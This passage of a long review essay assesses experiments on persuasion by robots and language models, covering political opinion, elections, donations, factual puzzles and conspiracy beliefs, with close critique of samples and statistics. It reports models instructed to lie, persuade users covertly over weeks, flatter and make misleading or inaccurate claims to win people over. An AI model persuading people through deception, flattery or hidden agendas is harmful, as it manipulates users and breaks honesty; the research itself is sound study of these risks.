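Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the machine heuristic, which should make people trust a robot's counting and doubt its happiness. It fits the social-response account better. Saunderson noticed participants saying "ooh" and "aww" at the emotional robot, and took this as a sign that people treat robots as social beings when the robots behave like people. Much of this may depend on the robot having a body. People might respond less warmly to a chatbot that typed the same sentence, because it couldn't clutch its hands to its chest.

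In a later experiment, described in U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, 32 volunteers did memory tasks with the humanoid robot Pepper. People resisted Pepper's suggestions when it behaved as an authority, even though the tasks had correct answers. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority, or may have found it domineering or felt that it threatened their autonomy. Offers of a reward persuaded people more than threats of a penalty did. So on these objective tasks too, people responded to how the robot treated them as well as to the information it gave, although 32 people is a small sample for such a broad conclusion.

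### A robot therapist

Alam and colleagues tested whether a robot's emotional appeal could do harm. They asked people online what they thought of robot psychologists, then showed them a video of about a minute in which the robot Pepper argued in favor of robot psychologists. The analysis covers 115 people. In the emotional version, Pepper told the story of Lisa, a patient who had lost her baby and rocked a toy doll in her arms. Pepper promised to stay by her side. In the logical version, Pepper gave four reasons why it would make a good therapist. One was that about 62% of some 400 surveyed psychologists had described themselves as depressed, whereas a robot is immune to its patients' moods.

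Participants rated robot psychologists before and after the video on four scales from −3 to 3, for a total between −12 and 12. The effect of the appeal depended on whether the participant's attitude was based on feelings or reasons (p = .014). The researchers then analysed positive and negative changes separately, with these average results.

| Direction of change | Basis of attitude | Emotional story | List of reasons |
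|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Feelings | +5.29 | +2.20 |
| Positive | Reasons | +0.71 | +2.60 |
| Negative | Feelings | −4.23 | −5.23 |
| Negative | Reasons | −7.11 | −3.25 |

The appeals differed significantly in the first and last rows. The last row shows the backfire among people whose attitudes were based on reasons and who turned against robot psychologists. Those who had heard the story shifted further against them than those who had heard the list.

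That comparison rests on only 17 people, and its design is a bigger problem than its size. Random assignment makes the people who hear a story comparable to the people who hear a list, but not the subsets who were put off, because the appeal itself affects who ends up in each subset. The analysis also leaves out how many people each appeal put off. If the story had turned three people strongly against robot psychologists and the list had turned thirty mildly against them, this method would count the story as the worse failure.

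The list of reasons was not a safe choice overall either. On average, people liked the idea of a robot psychologist slightly less after hearing Pepper argue for it. The study reports an average change of −0.21 for its 66 men and −2.43 for its 49 women, which works out to about −1.2 for everyone.

Pepper also told the story in an Indian accent and gave the list of reasons in a British one. When people in an early test read the scripts beside a picture of Pepper, they didn't rate the story as significantly more emotional than the list, or the list as significantly more logical than the story. Using the British voice for both scripts didn't help. With the Indian voice for both, the story scored 60 out of 100 for emotion and the list 50, a borderline result (p = .05). The researchers therefore kept the Indian voice for the story. They chose the British voice for the list partly because earlier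 research had found that listeners think it sounds intelligent.

That choice makes the accent a credibility appeal, which only the logical script had. In the main experiment, the story aroused more emotion than the list (42 against 24 out of 100), and listeners found the list more logical (72 against 63). But these videos can't show how much of the difference in attitudes came from the words and how much from the voices. Showing both scripts in both accents would have separated the two effects. The researchers tried all four combinations in early tests, but measured only how emotional and logical each video seemed.

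Another difficulty is that the researchers couldn't assign people's attitudes at random, as Edwards had in effect done by creating new ones in the laboratory. Instead, the first author read each person's opinion of robot psychologists and classed it as based on feelings (70%) or reasons. The same author classified the opinions again a month later and made the same decision 98% of the time, which shows consistency but not that anyone else would have agreed. The rules also counted flat rejections and bare questions as feelings, so the two groups may have differed in how hostile or undecided they were, which could explain why they reacted differently to Pepper.

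A backfire of this kind is somewhat plausible. Alam and colleagues report that Haddock and colleagues (2008) found one, without a robot, when people who enjoy thinking hard received an emotional message. But a backfire with robots is still a hypothesis for a larger study to test, and not yet a good reason to follow the paper's suggestion that robots in fields such as mental health should use logic by default.

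### The trouble with one script

Small samples are common in research on persuasive robots. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022) covered 60 studies from a search in August 2019, of which 32 had fewer than 20 participants and only three had more than 100. An experiment that splits 20 people evenly between two appeals has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true difference is at least about 1.25 standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 25 points assumed earlier, that is 31 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more than most people would change their minds after listening to a robot for half an hour.

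Most of the studies also took place in a laboratory and lasted a single session. Liu and colleagues warn that a robot's novelty wears off quickly, which could matter a lot for appeals that depend on charm. They found mixed results for strategies that people use to persuade each other, perhaps because a robot's goodwill can seem insincere. One participant said it was nice of the robot to show goodwill, but "I'm just not sure if he (the robot) is sincere."

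Even a large sample wouldn't solve the problem of having only one script for each appeal. Liu and colleagues give an example from research on peer pressure. Three experiments with similar designs tested whether a group of robots could make people conform. The first found no significant effect, but people did conform in the second, where the robots acted in unison, and in the third, which mixed robots with human peers. The result depended on how the researchers staged the peer pressure.

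The size of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose an experimenter writes k scripts for each appeal and n people hear each appeal, spread evenly over its scripts. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual scores, as before, and let τ be the standard deviation of how persuasive different scripts of the same kind are. The variance of the difference between the two appeals' averages is then

2τ²/k + 2σ²/n.

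The second term shrinks as more people take part, but the first shrinks only with more scripts. With invented values of σ = 25 and τ = 3, one script and 1,000 people per appeal give a variance of 18 + 1.25 and a standard error of 4.4 points. Ten times as many people would reduce the standard error only to 4.3, whereas 20 scripts per appeal with the original 1,000 people would reduce it to 1.5.

An ordinary significance test on two scripts includes only the second term. A significant result is therefore good evidence that this story about a cat works better or worse than those shelter statistics, but much weaker evidence about stories and statistics in general. Saunderson and Nejat's second study has the same problem because it reused the first study's two strategies. Experiments with language models have an advantage because a model can write a different message for every participant.

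### Varying both the appeal and the task

Few experiments vary both the task and the appeal. Adler and colleagues promoted only Tai Chi, Novozhilova and colleagues asked only for donations, Alam and colleagues asked only about robot psychologists, and the jelly-bean studies used only that one task. Comparing these studies wouldn't fairly test whether the task matters, and their results give no sign that it does, since a plea worked best on the objective task and positive emotion worked best on the subjective one.

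One experiment close to this topic is Santos's (2022) master's thesis at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, *The impact of analytical and intuitive appeals on the persuasiveness of e-commerce*. Santos randomly assigned 144 people to read a shopping chatbot's recommendation of either a phone or a video game. Buyers can judge most of a phone's qualities from its specifications, but they have to play a game to know whether it's good. Choosing a phone is therefore the more objective task, though neither choice has a correct answer.

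The recommendations described each product's features in either "analytic" or "intuitive" language. In the analytic version, the phone was "able to effectively observe and analyze your day-to-day usage" to save battery, while in the intuitive version it could "quickly sense and predict" that usage. These descriptions only weakly contrast logic with emotion. The analytic text contains no evidence or reasoning, and the intuitive text seems unlikely to evoke pity, hope or fear. Participants also read the recommendation in a questionnaire rather than conversing with the chatbot.

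The thesis measured how useful and credible people found the recommendation, and whether they intended to buy the product. Averaged over the two products, the wording had no significant effect on any of the three outcomes, but its effect on perceived usefulness depended on the product (p = .022). The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| | Analytic wording | Intuitive wording | Analytic minus intuitive |
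|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 3.64 | 3.45 | 0.19 |
| Video game | 3.27 | 3.62 | −0.35 |

The difference of differences is 0.19 − (−0.35) = 0.54, and the better wording changes with the product, as Santos had predicted. The claim in the thesis's abstract that product type plays no moderating role is therefore too strong. But the result is fragile. Judging by the spread of the scores, the phone's 0.19 is only about one standard error from zero, and the game's −0.35 is less than two. Testing three outcomes also raises the chance of a fluke. The usual simple correction lowers the significance threshold from .05 to about .017, and the p-value of .022 doesn't meet it.

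The interaction wasn't significant for credibility (p = .338) or for intention to buy (p = .130), which is the closest of the three measures to persuasion. But the experiment was too small to show whether the best appeal depends on the product, let alone on whether a question has a right answer. With 144 people and a standard deviation of about 0.8, the standard error of a difference of differences is 4 × 0.8/√144, or 0.27 points, so an experiment of this size would miss a true interaction of half a point about half the time.

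Santos found slightly better support for matching the wording to the person. Compared with other participants, those who said they trusted their intuition responded better to intuitive than to analytic wording, both in their intention to buy (p = .029) and in how credible they found the recommendation (p = .016). Santos found no equivalent result for people who enjoy analytical thinking, which resembles the one-sided pattern in Edwards's experiments. However, the thesis's measure of analytical thinking was less reliable than its measure of intuition, which would make a matching effect harder to find among analytical thinkers.

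A better test could be simple, using the same two robots and jar of beans. Some participants would be asked how many beans the jar holds, and others which colour of bean tastes best. Each robot would suggest a different answer, one using a logical or an emotional appeal and the other staying neutral. For both questions, the outcome would be the share of people who chose the persuading robot's answer. The standard deviation of a two-valued outcome is at most 0.5, so about 780 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between the two questions in the emotional appeal's lead over the logical one. If the difference were 10 points, the experiment would need more than 3,000 people and several scripts for each appeal.

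## Language models on political and social opinions

The largest experiments on persuasion by language models are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al.) reports three of them, run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

Participants chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them of a political stance. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts, or sets of instructions for the conversation.

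### Eight ways to argue

| Prompt | Instruction | Closest kind of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | Logical |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | Emotional, though a story can also inform |
| Moral reframing | Connect the stance to the listener's core moral values | Emotional or logical |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | Relational |
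| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones | Social pressure |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in the British Parliament | Mixed |
| Mega | Use any or none of the strategies above | Mixed |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | Left to the model |

The last column is a rough classification that the experiments didn't test.

The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Averaged across the studies, it beat the basic prompt by 2.29 points. No other prompt beat the basic prompt by more than 1.37 points, so storytelling was at least 0.9 points less effective than information. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Conversations were limited to ten turns, so deep canvassing may have done worse partly because the model spent several turns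 listening and had fewer left for arguing.

These differences are small compared with the effect of having the conversation. A model given no particular strategy had nearly four fifths of the effect of one given the information prompt.

### Counting claims

To explain the result, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

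Prompts that produced more claims per conversation also tended to change opinions more (correlation 0.76). Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. At 0.30 points per claim, 15 extra claims would correspond to 4.5 points of persuasion.

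However, with only eight prompts, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, which is too wide to show how closely persuasion follows the number of claims. The information prompt ranked first on both measures, so it probably accounts for much of the correlation. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or organise its case better.

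Another of their results suggests that the number of claims only partly explains persuasion. They trained a reward model, which predicted the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, and used it to choose replies for some of the open models. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the gain. The chosen replies were presumably better in some other way, but counting claims can't establish whether they were better reasoned or just warmer. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions in the three experiments.

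### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% of claims scored above 50. But the information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, it was 56% versus 70% in one study and 72% versus 82% in another.

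Combining these shares with the number of claims gives a rough estimate of what listeners heard. With the information prompt, 25 claims from GPT-4o would include about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate ones. With another prompt, 10 claims would include about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones. Listeners would therefore hear more accurate claims with the information prompt, but also many more inaccurate ones.

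Other changes to the models had the following effects, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model chooses the replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

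The last row suggests that false claims are a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. The researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, makes the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of good evidence. Listeners still hear the false claims, though, which matters for whether such persuasion is manipulative.

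### Do facts beat feelings?

In the experiments, telling a model to provide evidence worked better than the seven alternatives. This doesn't show that logical appeals beat emotional ones on matters of opinion, because none of the alternatives was a purely emotional appeal. No prompt asked the model to arouse pity, guilt or fear. The storytelling prompt came closest, but it told the model to share personal experiences. A model has none, so a human storyteller might have done better.

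The choice of issues also gave factual arguments an advantage, because opinions about policy depend partly on facts. The experiments included no tasks with a correct answer and no questions of pure taste, so they can't show whether the advantage of facts changes with the type of task.

The researchers also did not measure whether each person's attitude was based on beliefs or feelings. The result fits the information account, the machine heuristic and even Millar's proposal about long-held attitudes.

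A later study of real petitions by Hackenburg and colleagues did include an emotional prompt, which told some models to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid imagery and talk of injustice. Compared with a neutral conversation, this prompt raised the share of people who signed by somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 percentage points. Presenting facts about the issue was the weakest strategy for gaining signatures and raised the share by 16.2 points.

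Emotional appeals therefore produced more signatures than those facts did, but by at most 4.4 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 2.2 points, so the true gap may be close to zero. The best strategy, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others.

### Taking facts away from voters

The drop that PsyPost reported when chatbots couldn't use facts comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In the study, models argued for one of two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). They rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

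The main measure is the gap between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's. Because the chatbots argued for opposing candidates, this gap is about twice the effect of one conversation, and it isn't comparable with the points in the British experiments. In the United States, the gap was about 3 points among the 2,241 participants who passed an attention check.

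In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the researchers also varied the instructions. Their regression results imply these gaps.

| Instructions to the model | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Don't tailor the message to the listener | not tested | 8.4 |
| No guidance on style or strategy | not tested | 8.1 |
| No facts or reasoning | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Preventing the chatbots from using facts reduced their persuasive effect by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. In Poland, the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent, Rafał Trzaskowski, when it couldn't use facts.

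Besides facts, the prompt for this condition banned rationality, critical thinking and any strategy based on reasons, so it amounted to a ban on logical appeals. It still encouraged analogies and metaphors, as the standard prompt did. One resulting message compared Mark Carney, a candidate in Canada, to the captain of a ship in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. This is vague praise, and a speechwriter who wanted to stir voters' feelings would probably choose something stronger, such as a family that can't pay its rent. Lin and colleagues therefore show that facts and reasons add a lot to a bland message, but not that they persuade better than a good emotional appeal.

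The Polish experiment also tested chatbots that couldn't tailor their messages. They used less storytelling, empathic listening and rapport-building than the standard chatbots, but kept their facts. Their effect was 1.6 points smaller, which could easily be chance. The gap they produced was 6.2 points bigger than the gap produced by chatbots without facts, a difference of about three standard errors. This is the best evidence in these experiments that facts persuaded voters more than warmth or stories did. It's indirect, because these chatbots also stopped responding to each voter's own concerns, so they may have become less relevant as well as less warm.

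The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, withholding facts cut the effect on intentions to vote for Pierre Poilievre from 9.8 percentage points to 2.9. The reduction wasn't significant for Carney, or for either candidate in the first round in Poland.

In Canada, the more persuasive condition also produced more accurate claims. Claims in the standard conversations scored 4.7 points higher for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those that remained in the "no facts" conversations. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy in the British experiments may therefore come from pushing a model to supply as much evidence as it can, rather than from using evidence in general.

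### Competing with debaters and canvassers

If information makes a chatbot persuasive, one reason could be that it types faster than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this as their main explanation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the three experiments on political attitudes, every model used the information prompt and argued for one of ten British policy stances.

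The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points.

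The researchers then slowed the AI down. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The constrained version waited about as long as a debater and aimed for the same average length. Since models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers recalculated the target every day as

(E − pM) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the sample, its target for the second half would be (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words.

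With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

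This supports the information account, but a shorter message has less room for everything, including stories and sympathy. A cleaner test would keep the length the same and vary only the number of claims. The researchers found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were in the same model. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up.

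The tie is harder to explain by the number of claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. They therefore tied with the constrained AI while making less than half as many claims. They may have chosen better claims, or had an advantage in style or rapport that the count doesn't measure.

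In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The comparison is rough because people chose their own approach instead of being randomly assigned one, and a natural storyteller might have done worse with statistics. But it gives no sign that stories work better when a human tells them, or that facts have an advantage at human speed, when a persuader may manage only a handful of them.

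Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Raising money with facts

The fourth experiment was about donating money, which is a more subjective task than judging a policy. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

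Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect.

A logical appeal can raise money, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test an emotional prompt, so the AI might have raised even more with a story about one child. The AI could also write faster and at greater length than the canvassers, as in the unconstrained political conversations, so its lead could come from speed or length as much as from the type of appeal.

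The conversations may have felt emotional to participants, who afterwards rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotional activation. This may be partly a halo effect, in which people who had given money rated everything about their partner more highly. But facts about what a donation does for a child can also be moving, like the casualty figures that Wang and colleagues' coders labelled emotional.

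### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, people were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people when the subject comes up naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to versions of a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against its user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it came up.

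The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36. Much of the difference probably arose because 40% of the people with the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had similar instructions, the participants' attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, so such instructions could work once people discussed the topic.

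The covert assistant was supposed to mention basic income only in passing and at most once per session. A passing remark has room for one or two facts, far fewer than the 25 or more that made GPT-4o so persuasive in the British experiments. An emotional appeal might lose less of its persuasive force at this length, but the experiment didn't vary the type of appeal.

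## Language models on questions with a correct answer

Political opinions mix facts with values. To study persuasion about facts alone, Jones and colleagues had language models argue with people about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One of their 30 questions was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. The level goes down, but only 19% of the students who tried the question without help got it right.

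### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In each of four experiments, participants answered the questions (24 in the last experiment and all 30 in the others), rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor". In the first three experiments, the participants were students and the advisor was GPT-4.5. It was instructed to talk the participant into an assigned answer, build rapport, and lie if that helped. Messages were limited to about 300 characters, and most conversations ended after about six messages.

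In the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often participants agreed with the assistant at the end of the fifth conversation.

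| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's original answer | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Confident and correct | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | Confident and correct | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the track record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = .35), so it isn't evidence that being wrong makes an assistant more persuasive. Still, 48% of people followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, even though they had been about 95% sure, on average, of the correct answer they gave up. Feedback helped a lot, though not completely. In Experiment 1, people rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still ended up with its answer.

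Experiment 3 also tested how much the conversation added by showing some participants only a hint, which named an answer as correct without giving a reason. Across the feedback and track-record conditions, the assistant persuaded people 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with a hint. If people simply deferred to machines on technical questions, the hint should have worked about as well as the conversation. But the model was also instructed to build rapport, so the experiment can't show how much of the 25-point gap came from its reasoning and how much from its friendliness.

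Experiment 4 replaced the students with adults recruited online and compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. People agreed with GPT-5 after 83% of conversations and with humans after 65%. A perfect track record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped humans. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for humans. One explanation is that people who had the right answer often explained it badly. When arguing for a true answer, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, including a claim that Mount Everest isn't a mile tall. GPT-5 did so in about 5%.

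### When the truth helps

If logical appeals work because people can follow the reasoning, a true answer should be easier to argue for than a false one. Jones and colleagues tested this using the conversations in which people couldn't infer the answer from the assistant's record. Among people who disagreed with them, the models persuaded 81% when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood.

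This advantage depended on how sure people were. The estimated advantage of the truth was about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. Most of the change came from people who had been right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, their estimated chance of giving up the correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who had been wrong, the estimated chance of giving up their answer fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range.

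Hints given without an argument were no more persuasive when they were true. Among people without feedback in Experiment 3, true hints succeeded 25% of the time and false ones 32%, compared with 81% and 48% in conversation. People therefore got something from the argument that they couldn't get from the answer alone.

They were partly picking up on the model's concessions. Models abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended the truth. Nearly half of these concessions involved one question, which asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The answer is day 9, and a model that defends day 5 has to explain why the starter would then need five days to double once. Without the concessions, the truth's overall advantage was of borderline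 statistical significance (p = .053), but it depended more strongly on confidence.

In practice, the truth advantage protects people only modestly. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. For the many who were unsure, an argument for the wrong answer worked about as well as one for the right answer. A logical appeal can evidently persuade people on an objective question even when they can't tell whether the logic is good. People who said they knew a subject well were no harder to persuade about it. People who dislike effortful thinking were somewhat easier to persuade, which is consistent with the elaboration likelihood model.

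It's less clear whether humans benefit more than models from arguing for true answers. In the last conversations of Experiment 4, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap between true and false answers was significant only for humans, but the two gaps didn't differ significantly from each other (p = .27).

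### Flattery and mathematics

Jones and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label all 3,563 conversations for 14 features of the persuader's behavior, such as using mathematics, citing experts or complimenting the participant's intelligence. They then tested which features were associated with successful persuasion when a model and a participant disagreed.

They report these associations as odds ratios. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure. If a model succeeds in 60% of its conversations without flattery, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Flattery had an odds ratio of 1.55, so the odds in otherwise similar conversations with flattery would be 1.5 × 1.55, or about 2.3, which is a success rate of about 70%. A ratio below 1 means that success was less likely when the feature was present.

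Misleading statements were also associated with success (1.51), though human coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Appeals to authority (0.56) and acknowledging the participant's point of view (0.39) were associated with failure. Mathematics wasn't significantly associated with either outcome. When the researchers analysed the features together, only flattery and misleading statements still had significant associations.

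These figures don't show that flattery persuades people, because a model that types "you're spot on!" may be replying to someone who has just accepted its answer. Acknowledgment could look less persuasive than it is, because a model says "I see why you'd think that, but..." to someone who is resisting. To reduce these problems, Jones and colleagues looked at the model's opening message alone and adjusted for whether the participant had begun with a question, a statement, a challenge or a disagreement. Flattery was then the only feature associated with success, with an odds ratio of 2.49. That makes a causal effect more plausible, but participants who began hesitantly could still have been both more likely to receive a compliment and easier to persuade.

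The result for mathematics is also hard to interpret, because models used mathematics more when the participant disagreed with them and on questions that called for a calculation. The 14 features included no category for ordinary facts or for step-by-step reasoning outside mathematics, so a conversation without mathematics could still contain many reasons. The result therefore isn't a comparison of logical appeals with emotional ones.

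A model can persuade people without much flattery. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%. Yet GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any track record. GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations. It also made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 when defending a falsehood (84% against 66%). Flattery might still help a model that uses it. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some assistants to compliment people and others not to, while both give the same reasons.

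### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories can also be checked, at least in principle, but believers may have defended theirs for years, whereas students have little invested in canoes. In 2024, Costello and colleagues used a chatbot's tailored counterevidence to reduce belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The reductions in their two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is large for an attempt to correct a conspiracy theory. The effect was still there two months later, and the conversations also weakened belief in conspiracies that they hadn't covered. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, so this persuasion didn't have the accuracy problems of the British political experiments.

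In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the published analysis had applied the rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The problems don't seem to have produced the result. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers told the journal about the problems themselves, and that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In September the researchers posted corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20% and lasts two months.

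The 2024 study couldn't show which part of the conversation was responsible, so the same researchers ran a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). They asked 1,290 believers to describe a conspiracy theory and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average rating was 82. Each person then had three rounds of chat with GPT-4, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

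| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original approach | 10.9 |
| AI informs, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did significantly worse than the original. Its instructions were nearly the same as the ban on facts and reasons in the Canadian and Polish election experiments, but here the model offered stories, analogies and appeals to feeling rather than vague praise for a politician. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. This version is therefore a much better test of emotional appeals, and they worked poorly.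 The 3.8 points may even overstate their effect, because the model also told people plainly that it thought the theory was false.

The test still isn't perfect, because the researchers banned reasons and left the model to find a substitute. A model told to write the most moving appeal it could might have done better. The ban also removed several things at once, including specific facts, citations and logical rebuttals.

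The version that only gave people information used about as much evidence as the original but far less rapport and common ground, and belief fell just as much. But each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, so warmth could have had an undetected effect of a few points.

Costello and colleagues also rated the strategies in the model's first messages. Holding the other strategies and the version of the conversation constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in factual rebuttal was associated with an extra fall of 4.9 points, and the same increase in the use of sources and experts with an extra fall of 3.2 points. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had associations close to zero. These are correlations, like the odds ratios for flattery. The result for sources and experts is the opposite of the one on the puzzles, where appeals to authority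 were associated with failure. An expert's opinion may be more useful on a question such as how steel behaves in a fire, which few people can work out themselves, than on a puzzle that a few lines of reasoning can settle. Or the model may have cited experts on the puzzles mainly when it was already losing.

The short version's results complicate the idea that more claims mean more persuasion. It had 18 claims per conversation, down from 26. If each claim added 0.30 points of persuasion, as in the British political experiments, this cut would have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. Instead, belief fell slightly further than in the original version, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes a loss that large. On conspiracies, a few facts that answer the believer's own reasons may account for most of the persuasion.

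A second study, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, supports this. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8. Members of a control group also wrote out their reasons for believing, but then chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Their belief changed by only 1.4 points. Most of the effect therefore didn't require a relationship with the chatbot, or even a reply from the believer.

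### Facts that mislead, and people who resist

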